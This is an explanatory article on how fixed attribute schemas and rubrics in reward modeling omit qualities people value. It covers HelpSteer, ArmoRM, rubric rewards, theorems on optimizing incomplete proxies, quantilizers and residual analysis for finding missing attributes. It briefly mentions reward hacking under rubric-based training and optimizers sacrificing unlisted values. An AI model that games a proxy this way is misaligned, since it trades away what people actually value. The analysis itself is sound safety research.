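# Detecting what a fixed attribute schema for human preferences leaves out

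## What is an attribute schema, and what does it do to considerations it does not list?

An attribute schema is a fixed list of named qualities, such as correctness, completeness and tone, on which raters score every option, together with a rule for combining the scores into one number. AI developers use these schemas to represent what people prefer, mostly when training and testing large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model responds to text from a user (the prompt), and there is often no mechanical way to check whether the response is good. So developers collect human judgments and build an automatic scorer that imitates them. If the scorer uses a schema, a quality that sways people's overall judgments but is missing from the list gets no weight of its own in whatever the developers go on to train. Such a quality is called an omitted attribute.

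### Preference data and reward models

The raw material is usually preference data, in which an annotator sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. This choice is a holistic judgment, meaning an overall verdict that doesn't require scores on listed attributes. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset with both attribute scores and holistic judgments for the same responses. Annotators rated each response on five attributes, then chose between the two responses on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better" in either direction. They had to give a reason for their choice and could not declare a tie.

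From choices like these, developers train a reward model, which scores responses as people would. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the common design: a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and a response. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects these numbers to choices:

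P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log P over the dataset.

The finished reward model then stands in for the annotators during reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training. The language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Lambert calls this reward "at best a proxy objective". A proxy is a measurable objective that developers optimize in place of what people value.

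### From one score to several

A single score does not show what produced it. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which 40% of a response's high score comes from its helpfulness and 60% from its length. A developer who saw only the total would have no way to notice this. Seeing the two parts separately would let the developer spot the fault and move all the weight to helpfulness.

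Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, sets out how this works in practice. Raters give each response a separate score on each attribute. The reward model learns to predict all of those scores, and a weighted sum turns the predictions a₁ to aₙ into one reward:

S = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Some developers fix the weights by hand and some train a second network to set them. Others write a new list of criteria for every prompt.

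**Fixed rating scales.** The best-known example is NVIDIA's *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), in which about 200 annotators in the United States rated 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes. A successor dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), kept the same five. The last two columns show how strongly each attribute correlates with helpfulness.

| Attribute | What annotators rated | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
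|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | How useful the response is overall | – | – |
| Correctness | No factual errors, and everything the prompt asks for is there | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | Clear, consistent, free of repetition | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | From words a child understands to an expert's vocabulary | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | From terse to long-winded, given what the prompt calls for | 0.26 | 0.06 |

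"Helpfulness" is a holistic judgment, listed alongside the qualities that contribute to it. "Correctness" combines accuracy with completeness. Relevance has no scale of its own, and irrelevance is mentioned only in the descriptions of the two lowest levels of correctness. An accurate, complete answer that obscures its point with unrequested material would lose marks on the verbosity scale, if anywhere, and that scale measures something else.

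An earlier dataset, Open Assistant, had ratings for creativity and humor. Wang and colleagues deliberately left both out because they help in story writing but can do harm in a business setting. They call their list "not exhaustive". The four attributes besides helpfulness together account for 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Missing qualities could explain part of the remaining 27%, but so could disagreement among raters or a nonlinear relationship. *ORBIT* (2026), which presents a method for steering a model's behavior, still uses helpfulness, coherence and verbosity from this list as its targets.

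Fixed weights are crude, since safety should count for a lot when a prompt could lead to a dangerous answer and for little when the user wants help with algebra. ArmoRM, the reward model from *Interpretable Preferences*, handles this with a gating network, a small network that takes the prompt as input and outputs one weight per attribute. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. The 19 attributes come from eight public datasets and include honesty, safety and code readability. The researchers first trained the model to predict the 19 ratings, then froze that part and trained only the gating network on pairwise choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula.

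ArmoRM learns its weights from holistic judgments, but its list of 19 attributes is fixed beforehand. If annotators preferred a response for a reason outside the list, training could only shift weight among the listed attributes. An unlisted consideration can still affect the total score through the few listed attributes that rate overall quality. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) count the need for a fixed, pre-defined schema among the limitations of such designs, though they also train one version of their model on ArmoRM's 19 attributes.

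**Prompt-specific rubrics.** A rubric is a list of weighted written criteria against which a grader checks an output. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, survey the field and separate analytic rubrics, which grade each quality on a scale, from atomic ones, which reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the basic formula for the yes-or-no kind:

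reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

In their experiments on medical and scientific questions, a language model with access to a reference answer wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. It labeled each criterion, and the researchers turned the labels into weights of 1.0 for "essential", 0.7 for "important", 0.3 for "optional", and 0.9 for "pitfall", a common error to avoid. A second language model, the verifier, decides which criteria a response meets. If there is one essential, one important and one optional criterion, a response that meets only the essential and optional ones earns 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a variant with negative weights for undesirable properties, and explicitly treats the total as a proxy.

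Gunjal and colleagues also tried one generic list for all prompts, with items such as "response is concise". It did worse, and they think this was because it missed requirements of particular prompts. They are probably right, but the generic list also weighted every item equally, so the comparison changed two things.

Criteria written for a specific prompt can also leave out something the user asked for. Lambert reprints a rubric for a prompt in which a museum curator wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibit on ancient mysteries. Its ten criteria cover the number of artifacts, their different cultures and periods, their history, the sense of intrigue, and the clarity and style of the writing. None mentions obscurity, so a response built around the Antikythera mechanism and other famous objects could meet all ten.

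### Why developers want named attributes

Named scores can be inspected individually. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, lets a user analyze each of ArmoRM's 19 attributes separately and look for conflicts between them. Named scores are also easier to adjust. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe points out that safety policies change often, and that a developer who relies on preference data must then adjust or re-collect it, whereas a developer with a written list can edit the list. Rating responses one at a time also takes less work than comparing every pair, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of responses. For rubrics, a language model does the grading.

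Accuracy is a weaker reason. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a reward model that had learned all five attributes scored 92.4 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher. A model that had learned only helpfulness scored 93.0. The extra attributes gave more insight into the responses but did not improve the ranking. But in the original HelpSteer experiments, which used the ratings to train a chatbot directly, dropping any one of the five attributes lowered the chatbot's score on a standard test from 7.54 to between 6.92 and 7.17. Gunjal and colleagues also found that their best rubric method beat training on a judge's bare 1-to-10 rating by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written rubrics.

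### What "no weight" means

Take a simplified medical case. A developer scores answers to patients' questions on correctness, C, and completeness, K. People who read the answers also care about relevance, R: whether the answer keeps to what the patient asked. All three are standardized, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the holistic value of an answer is

H = 0.5C + 0.3K + 0.4R

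Increasing relevance by one standard deviation while holding the other two fixed thus adds 0.4 to the value of an answer. K and R correlate at −0.5 because answers that cover more material tend to stray further from the question. C is independent of both. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible.

The developer's score contains only a term for C and a term for K. Relevance has no weight in the strict sense that two answers with the same correctness and completeness get the same score, even if one answers the patient's question and the other recounts the whole history of the disease.

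A score that leaves out relevance can still be related to it. Among ordinary answers, the more complete ones are on average less relevant, so rewarding completeness indirectly penalizes relevance. If the correlation were positive, rewarding completeness would indirectly reward relevance. Wang and colleagues found this effect in a real system, ArmoRM, where most attributes correlated strongly with verbosity, so scores meant to reflect other qualities also rewarded length. They corrected for this by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute, chosen to bring the correlation to zero on a reference dataset. They could do this because verbosity was on their list, whereas an unlisted quality has no scores to subtract.

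Hidden credit can also disappear during optimization, because a correlation measured in one set of responses may not hold in the responses that optimization produces. If doctors who write complete answers also tend to write kind ones, because both take effort, then a schema that lists completeness will also favor kind answers. But a language model trained on that schema can raise completeness in ways no doctor would, such as appending every known side effect of a drug, without making its answers kinder. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), which draws on 317 million human preference judgments in seven creative domains, reports a similar shift. Optimizing texts toward criteria stated in words moved them away from the part of people's preferences that such criteria do not capture. Medical answers may behave differently from creative work, where taste counts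 for more.

### Omission and three other faults

A schema that omits nothing can still fail people if its weights are wrong. In the medical case, if a developer listed relevance but gave it a weight of 0.05, answers would stray off topic almost as much as if relevance were absent, and the fix would be to raise the weight. Weights that start out sensible can also become wrong during training. Chen and colleagues cite work in which the weights people had assigned to criteria increasingly diverged from how informative the criteria were as training went on.

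A schema can also list the right quality while the grader measures it badly. A verifier might mark an answer as relevant because it repeats the patient's words. Chen and colleagues report that even the strongest language models make errors when they check rubric criteria, and that their verdicts shift with the wording of the criteria. Human ratings can be too coarse. When two responses in the HelpSteer2 data had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Because helpfulness was already the overall verdict, the coarse five-step scale seems a likelier cause than a missing attribute.

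The rule for combining attributes can also be wrong. A weighted sum lets strength on one attribute make up for weakness on another, but people often do not judge that way. If an answer names the wrong drug, a clear explanation of how to take it is worthless, yet a weighted sum would still give credit for the explanation. The survey describes this as false credit, which arises when criteria depend on one another but the formula adds them as if they were independent.

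If a developer repaired all of these faults, omission would remain. The survey reports that rubrics written by language models lean toward surface features such as format and length, and tend to leave out whether a task is feasible and where the limits of safety lie. When researchers replaced them with rubrics from human annotators, the accuracy of the resulting judgments on 1,147 hard comparisons rose by an average of 27%, although the human authors may also have improved the wording and the weights. The medical case isolates omission more clearly. If two answers are equal on perfectly measured C and K, but people still reliably prefer the one that keeps to the question, no formula that uses only C and K can account for that preference, whatever its weights, because every such formula gives the two answers the same score.

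## When does optimizing an incomplete list make things worse?

Leaving relevance out of a score does not always do harm. If training made medical answers more correct and complete without changing their relevance, patients would be better off. The harm comes when improving the scored attributes reduces relevance. An answer has limited length and its reader has limited patience, so material added for completeness may crowd out what the patient asked about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this problem mathematically and proves conditions under which optimizing an incomplete list must eventually make things worse.

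### A model with limited resources

A state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute people care about. The model has four other parts:

- **True utility, U(s),** is the overall value of the state to people, like the holistic value H in the medical case. It rises whenever one attribute rises and the rest stay fixed.
- **The resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0,** determines which states are feasible. C also rises with every attribute, so lowering any attribute frees resources for the others.
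- **The lower bounds, b₁ to b_L,** are the lowest values the attributes can take.
- **The proxy** depends on only J of the L attributes, with J smaller than L, and rises with each of those J.

An optimizer then moves the world through feasible states, by any route, until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value. For a chatbot, the state would be the typical qualities of its answers and the optimizer would be reinforcement learning.

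If the state settles at a final point, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there (Theorem 1).

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the process settled at a point where relevance, an omitted attribute, was still above its minimum. Lowering relevance slightly would free resources without changing the proxy, which doesn't depend on relevance. Spending those resources on a small increase in completeness, which is on the list, would give a feasible state with a higher proxy score. The original state therefore did not maximize the proxy, so the process could not have settled there. The same argument works for every omitted attribute.

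The result depends on attributes competing for resources. If making answers less relevant freed nothing that could make them more complete, the proof would give no reason to expect relevance to fall. But the competition can be very slight. Politeness uses only a few of a chatbot's words, yet an optimizer that runs until no gain is left will eventually remove them.

The theorem also helps explain why hidden credit disappears, as it did in the earlier case of doctors whose complete answers tended to be kind. Doctors with effort to spare can improve both completeness and kindness by trying harder, but once they have none left, more of one means less of the other. The philosopher Sven Neth draws this connection in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), pointing out that driving omitted attributes to their minimum would break correlations that held before. Manheim and Garrabrant, in *Categorizing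 Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), call this kind of breakdown "extremal" because it appears when selection pushes the score to extreme values.

### Content recommendation

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that chooses which posts or videos to show. Its designers care about ad revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). True utility is the sum A + B + C + D. Users have limited attention and the page has limited space, so the squares of the four attributes can total at most 100. Ad revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, and the designers choose A + B as their proxy.

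The table shows one possible route, with every lower bound set to zero. The starting values are invented, but diversity and well-being start high, as they do in the example and might in a chronological or random feed.

| Stage | A | B | C | D | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with resources to spare | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
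| Best possible state | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Past the best state | 6.5 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| Back to the starting value | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest possible proxy | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first everyone gains, because the site can raise revenue and engagement without giving anything up. It then trades away some diversity and well-being, which is worthwhile while those are plentiful. After the balanced state, each trade is worse than the one before. The last step raises the proxy by about 0.14 and lowers true utility by about 1.9. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, true utility also rises, levels off and then falls. They tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and each eventually left people worse off than at the start.

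However, the result depends on the starting point. If all four attributes had started at 2, true utility would have been 8 at first, and fully optimizing the same proxy would have raised it to 14.1.

### When the loss has no limit

In the table, true utility cannot end below 14.1 because diversity and well-being cannot go below zero. Theorem 2 covers the case where omitted attributes can fall much further. It relies on a condition called compactness, which requires that for every utility level u, the set of all states that satisfy the resource constraint and are worth at least u, ignoring the lower bounds, is closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or worse than u.

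Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that compactness is equivalent to the following condition: for every level u, every incomplete proxy and every omitted attribute, there is a threshold such that, if the attribute's lower bound is below it, fully optimizing the proxy leaves true utility at or below u. Since u can be any number, the loss can be arbitrarily large if the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

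The argument from compactness to harm resembles the proof of Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that some state has the highest proxy score among all feasible states worth at least u. Lowering an omitted attribute slightly from that state and raising a listed one gives a higher proxy score than any feasible state worth at least u, so the states that maximize the proxy must be worth less than u. The lower bound matters because this step requires that the omitted attribute can still be lowered.

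Compactness is natural when attributes have diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase, divided by the resources the increase uses. Compactness holds if every attribute's sensitivity shrinks toward zero as the attribute grows, utility and resource use are each a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute, and the resources needed per unit of further increase never drop below some fixed positive amount.

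Where returns do not diminish, an omission may be harmless. Neth gives a case with two attributes, x and y, in which x + y can be at most 5 and true utility is x + 2y. Optimizing a proxy that counts only y pushes x to its minimum, which is also the best outcome for people, because a unit of y is always worth two units of x and uses the same amount of the limit.

### Two problems with compactness

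Neth accepts Theorem 1 but argues that compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another to identify when proxies do harm.

It is too weak because Theorem 2 tells us only what would happen if lower bounds were low enough, and they might not be. Neth's example has two attributes, such as happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, neither attribute can go below zero, and resources limit the world to states where

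2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Compactness holds, and the best feasible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a true utility of about 6.64. Suppose beauty (y) is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Optimization then drives y to 0 and x to about 4.25 wherever it begins, so the starting state determines whether true utility falls or rises. It falls from 6 to about 4.25 when optimization starts at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to about 4.25 when it starts at (2, 2).

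Changing the lower bound of y can change whether optimization makes things worse. With a bound of −1, the final state would be worth about 3.3, so optimization would hurt even the world that started at (2, 2). With a bound of −10, the final state would be worth about −5.7. Theorem 2 describes this growing loss, but whether it happens in a real case depends on how low the omitted attribute can go.

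Compactness is too strong a condition because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound. If u is set below that bound, every state that satisfies the resource constraint qualifies. The condition ignores the attributes' own lower bounds, so the set of qualifying states extends downward without limit and is not compact.

That exclusion is hard to defend. Neth replaces the true utility x + y with

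1 / (1 + e^(−(x + y)))

which squeezes all values between 0 and 1 without changing which of two states is better. Compactness now fails, yet a proxy of x still pushes the world from (3, 3) into the same inferior corner. Bounded scales are also common in preference data, where annotators rate responses from 0 to 4 and nothing can score below 0. A condition that rules out a worst possible answer is a poor guide to when optimizing an attribute schema does harm.

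### Balance conditions

Neth's replacements ask directly whether the omitted attributes matter enough.

**Minimal Balance** requires that every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. Full optimization leaves all omitted attributes at their minimum (Theorem 1), so under Minimal Balance the state that maximizes the proxy cannot be the best one for people. The condition holds in the happiness and beauty example, since y is 3.32 in the best state. But optimizing the proxy can still improve on the starting state, as it does from (2, 2).

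**Actual Balance** compares outcomes with the status quo. It holds if some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present state. Full optimization must then eventually leave people worse off than they are now. The condition holds from (3, 3), because the present state is worth 6 and no feasible state with y = 0 is worth more than about 4.25. It fails from (2, 2), because the present state is worth only 4.

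Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. The website in the table starts at 16. A feed with no diversity but 5.8 on each of the other three attributes would be worth about 17.3, which is more than the start, and so would a feed with no community well-being but 5.8 on each of the others. Actual Balance therefore fails for each omitted attribute individually. Optimizing A + B still lowers the value to 14.1, because it reduces both omitted attributes to zero. A developer who checked omitted attributes one at a time could miss this harm.

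These conditions also need less information about people's values than compactness does. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on how states are ranked, so stretching or squeezing the utility scale doesn't affect it. This suits preference data, because a choice between two responses shows which one the annotator prefers but not how much they value it.

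Neth defends Actual Balance on the grounds that the world is already somewhat well-rounded. A university department that maximizes its number of publications may gain by accepting slightly less significant papers, but if significance fell to the minimum, no number of papers would compensate. For chatbots, the plausibility of Actual Balance probably varies by attribute. An ordinary model mostly answers the question the user asked, and an irrelevant answer is worse than an ordinary one, however correct it is. But a humorless medical answer with better facts would be an improvement, so leaving humor off the list, as the HelpSteer researchers did, could do no harm there even in the long run.

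### How much does a proxy cost?

A developer may still prefer a bad proxy to an expensive attempt to measure everything. Neth defines two quantities that bear on this choice. Ideal proxy loss is the highest feasible true utility minus the true utility of the state that maximizes the proxy. Actual proxy loss is the true utility of the status quo minus the true utility of that same proxy-maximizing state.

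| Case | Ideal proxy loss | Actual proxy loss |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness and beauty, from (3, 3) | 2.40 | 1.75 |
| Happiness and beauty, from (2, 2) | 2.40 | −0.25 |
| Website, from (2, 2, 6, 6) | 5.86 | 1.86 |

A negative actual loss means that optimizing the proxy beats doing nothing. Even then, finding and maximizing true utility is worthwhile if the cost is no greater than the ideal loss. In the world that starts at (2, 2), the proxy without beauty already brings a small gain, but including beauty is still worth a cost of up to 2.40. This comparison is hard to make in practice because the cost of measurement and the value of outcomes must be in the same units. It also assumes that a single state maximizes the proxy.

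### A complete list can fail too

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that finding every attribute people care about would not be enough for a developer to ensure safety. They study what they call tradeoff proxies, which rise with every attribute in people's true utility but may trade one attribute for another at different rates than true utility does. For example, true utility might be 2a + b while the proxy is a + 2b.

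Their result assumes that the feasible values of all attributes are bounded, and that both true utility and the proxy are continuous and increase with every attribute. They call a proxy η-catastrophic, for a chosen utility level η, if optimizing it with ever greater power always brings expected true utility to η or below. They prove that such a proxy exists if and only if true utility is η or less somewhere on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise unless another falls.

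The first direction of the proof holds because a proxy that rises with every attribute can reach its maximum only on the frontier. Anywhere else, some attribute could improve without another getting worse. So if every frontier point gives people utility above η, no tradeoff proxy can bring them down to η. For the other direction, Cross and colleagues construct a proxy whose unique feasible maximum is at any chosen frontier point, including the one people like least.

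The paper's example is an AI system that runs a restaurant's kitchen on a fixed budget. Its goals are the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on each. There is still a proxy that rewards both but will lead the system to serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction completely.

Neth's happiness and beauty example shows how wrong the weights must be for optimizing the proxy to make things worse. Suppose the list includes both attributes and the proxy is wx + (1 − w)y. As long as y stays above its lower bound, the proxy is highest where 2^x = 20w and 2^y = 20(1 − w).

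| Weight on x | Weight on y | Final state | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | (3.32, 3.32) | 6.64 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | (4, 2) | 6.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | (4.17, 1) | 5.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |
| 1.00 | 0 | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |

With a weight of 0.05, beauty ends up at the same level as if the developer had left it off the list. For a world that starts at (3, 3), optimizing the proxy brings no benefit at weights of 0.80 and 0.20, and more lopsided weights do harm. The correct weights are equal, so a developer could get their ratio wrong by almost a factor of four and still improve on the starting point.

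This result is weaker than the theorems about omission in an important respect. Those theorems show that every incomplete proxy leads to a bad outcome under compactness and low enough lower bounds, whereas Cross and colleagues prove only that some complete proxy does. They don't address how likely training is to produce such a proxy, which would require knowing how probable each proxy is. "Catastrophic" also covers a wide range of outcomes, because its meaning depends on the chosen η. Reaching the worst feasible state requires an unusual set of options, containing a state that is neither better nor worse than any other on all attributes, which Cross and colleagues call "not terribly natural".

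Testing the proxy on a sample of cases would not show that it is safe to optimize either. If a proxy is within ε of true utility on every available option, choosing the option with the highest proxy score loses at most 2ε of true utility, because the proxy can overrate the chosen option by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. This guarantee requires the proxy to be accurate on every option, not just most of them. Cross and colleagues show, for a continuous world with a smooth spread of test cases, that a proxy can be accurate on an arbitrarily large share of cases and still give its highest score to the worst possible state. They build it by adding a very thin spike to true utility at that state. They acknowledge that this is not a natural proxy, but an optimizer selects high scores wherever they occur, so a rare error matters more in training than in a test.

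### What if optimization stops short of the limit?

These theorems all describe where optimization ends up, not how fast it gets there, so a developer cannot use them to predict whether harm will begin after a day of training or never arrive in practice. Neth acknowledges this and allows that proxies might be fine "if you don't optimize too hard." *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause catastrophe, also cautions that stronger optimization of a proxy does not always lower performance on the real target. In the website example, true utility stays at or above its starting level until the proxy has reached almost 99% of its possible gain, although a different optimization path could have caused harm much earlier.

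Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, within some region around the starting point, any increase in the proxy is a real improvement if two conditions hold. The proxy must contain the attributes with the highest sensitivities at the starting point and assign them the same value people do. The optimizer must also be efficient, meaning it never sacrifices an omitted attribute without using the freed resources for a listed one. The website meets the sensitivity condition at first, because revenue and engagement, at 2 each, are three times as sensitive as diversity and well-being, at 6 each. Once the state reaches (7, 7, 1, 1), diversity and well-being are seven times as sensitive as revenue and engagement, and further optimization of the same proxy does harm immediately. This is why Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell favor changing the proxy as conditions change. Without efficiency there is no safe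 region, since an optimizer could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, using a model without attributes. Under their conditions, a highly capable system that maximizes a fixed proxy for outcomes causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an impractically large amount of information about people's preferences. But if a penalty keeps the system close to its starting behavior, even a proxy with little information can improve on the starting point. This result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", guarantees that a suitable proxy and amount of optimization pressure exist but doesn't give a way to find them. They also acknowledge that limiting a system's capabilities limits the value it can produce.

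Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a form of mild optimization with a numerical guarantee. Her quantilizer takes a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a human might take, ranks them by the proxy and picks at random from the top few percent. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), choosing from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected harm of the trusted distribution, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times. The bound holds because selecting from the top tenth can make any particular action at most ten times as likely as before. This is attractive for incomplete lists because the bound covers harm to attributes that nobody has thought of. However, it is only as good as the trusted distribution, and MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025)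 predicts "a significant performance cost" from such methods and does not expect them to be a cost-effective safety measure.

A developer who relies on mild optimization must still know when to stop, and the proxy cannot show when that is. In the website table, the proxy rises at every stage, including those where true utility falls. The developer therefore needs evidence about overall value from outside the list.

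## How can holistic judgments reveal that an attribute is missing?

Holistic judgments can reflect attributes missing from the schema, because people react to a quality such as relevance whether or not a developer scores it. A developer can look for missing attributes in cases where the holistic judgments and the attribute scores do not match.

### Pairs that tie on every listed attribute

The simplest check comes from decision analysis, a field that builds formal models of choices between options with several competing goals. *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (Raiffa and Keeney, 1975), the manuscript of a standard textbook, requires a set of attributes to be complete, meaning that it covers everything important to the decision. *Coherent Criterion Family and Decision Aiding in the Description Problematic* (Roy) lists a similar requirement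 called exhaustiveness. *Problem Structuring for Multicriteria Decision Analysis Interventions* (Franco and Montibeller, 2010) includes completeness in a checklist for consultants, who may add an objective if the first set does not cover all the essential issues. A checklist gives the analyst a goal but no method for noticing that an attribute is missing.

Keeney (1975) says in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* that the finished model must give one option a higher utility than another if and only if the decision maker prefers it. The model calculates utility from the levels of the listed attributes, so options that tie on all of them get equal utilities. If the decision maker still reliably prefers one of these options, as with the medical answer that keeps to the question, the list is incomplete.

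A single choice is weak evidence of a missing attribute, because a person who is indifferent still has to pick something. Agreement between people is stronger evidence. Suppose that a reader's verdict on a medical answer equals the answer's holistic value plus random noise with a variance of 0.12, and that all the quantities are normally distributed. Two readers who independently compare two equally correct and complete answers would then agree two-thirds of the time. If relevance did not matter to them, they would agree half the time. The developer can run this test without knowing what is missing. Each reader should see the two answers in random order, because a shared habit of picking the first one would also produce agreement.

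This matched-pair test works with any weights and any combining rule, but it needs accurate, fine-grained scores, because two answers that both score 4 out of 4 for correctness may still differ in correctness.

Holistic judgments can reveal a missing attribute only if the options differ in that attribute. Keeney describes an early study by Yntema and Klem, who modeled pilots' judgments of how safe it was to land under various conditions. Their attributes were the cloud ceiling, the visibility and the fuel left at touchdown. Each of 20 US Air Force pilots chose the better situation in 40 pairs, and Yntema and Klem compared these choices with the ones the pilot's utility function implied. They found the results satisfactory. However, they had held all other relevant factors at a standard level. Wind also affects the safety of a landing, but it was the same in every pair, so the pilots' choices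 could not have shown that it was missing from the list.

### Residual analysis, step by step

Exact ties become rare as the attribute list grows, so the matched-pair test discards most of the data. In residual analysis, which uses all of the data, the developer predicts each holistic judgment from the attribute scores and then studies the residual, the part that the scores do not predict.

1. Collect holistic judgments from people who did not rate the attributes. A rater who already likes an answer may mark it up on every scale, which would let relevance leak into the correctness scores and hide the omission.
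2. Fit the judgments to the attribute scores. The usual method is linear regression, which finds the weights with the smallest average squared error.
3. Estimate the noise ceiling, the best prediction possible given that raters disagree with each other and with themselves.
4. Read the options with the largest positive and negative residuals, and look for a quality that separates the two groups.
5. Name a candidate attribute and have new raters score the options on it.
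6. Add the candidate to the regression and check whether predictions improve on held-out options, which played no part in the fitting or in the search for candidates.

The noise ceiling in step 3 takes only two independent judgments of each option. Each judgment is the option's shared value plus that reader's noise. Since the two readers' noises are unrelated, their judgments vary together only because of the shared value. The correlation between them is therefore

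(variance of the shared value) / (variance of one reader's judgments)

This is also the largest share of the variance in one reader's judgments that any model of the options could explain. It counts stable differences in taste between readers as noise. A developer who wanted to predict one person's judgments would instead ask that person to judge the same options twice.

Step 6 guards against accepting a useless attribute by mistake. Adding any feature to a regression, even a random one, improves the fit to the training data. A developer who tries 20 useless candidates, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, should also expect one to pass.

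### The medical example

The holistic value of a medical answer is H = 0.5C + 0.3K + 0.4R, where completeness K and relevance R correlate at −0.5. Its variance is

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.4² + 2 × 0.3 × 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.38

This is the systematic variance, the part that readers share. One reader's noise adds 0.12, for a total of 0.50.

The developer has scores only for correctness and completeness. Regression gives correctness its true weight of 0.5 but gives completeness 0.1 instead of 0.3, because its weight also absorbs the effect of relevance, which is missing. An answer that is one standard deviation more complete gains 0.3 in value from its completeness, but it is on average half a standard deviation less relevant, which lowers its value by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The regression assigns the net gain of 0.1 to completeness.

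| Part of one reader's judgments | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Explained by correctness and completeness (0.5² + 0.1²) | 0.26 | 52% |
| Systematic, but not explained by the schema | 0.12 | 24% |
| Rater noise | 0.12 | 24% |
| Total | 0.50 | 100% |

The schema leaves 48% of the variance unexplained. The noise ceiling is 0.38 / 0.50 = 76%, so half of the unexplained variance is something that readers agree on. Without the ceiling, the developer might attribute all of it to inconsistent readers. Averaging the verdicts of four readers makes the schema's shortfall clearer, because it cuts the noise variance to 0.03, which raises the ceiling to 93% but the schema's share only to 63%.

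Without noise, the residual would correlate with relevance at 0.87. With one reader's noise, the correlation is 0.61, which is still enough to make step 4 useful. Answers with residuals two standard deviations above average would be about 1.2 standard deviations more relevant than average, and those two standard deviations below would be about 1.2 less relevant. Someone who read the two groups side by side would have a fair chance of noticing that the first keeps closer to the patient's question.

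Adding accurate relevance scores to the regression raises the explained share to its 76% ceiling and restores the weight on completeness to 0.3. Real scores for a new attribute will be less accurate. If the noise in the relevance scores had as much variance as relevance itself, the explained share would rise only to 62%, and the weight on completeness only to 0.19. A candidate that closes only part of the gap may still be the right attribute, measured badly. It could also be one of several missing attributes, or just a correlate of the right one.

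### The omitted-variable formula

The shift in the weight on completeness is a case of what statisticians call omitted-variable bias. Suppose the true holistic value depends on n listed attributes, x₁ to xₙ, and one omitted attribute, z:

H = β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ + γz

The omitted attribute can always be split into a part that the listed attributes predict and a remainder, e, that is uncorrelated with all of them:

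z = δ₁x₁ + … + δₙxₙ + e

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

H = (β₁ + γδ₁)x₁ + … + (βₙ + γδₙ)xₙ + γe

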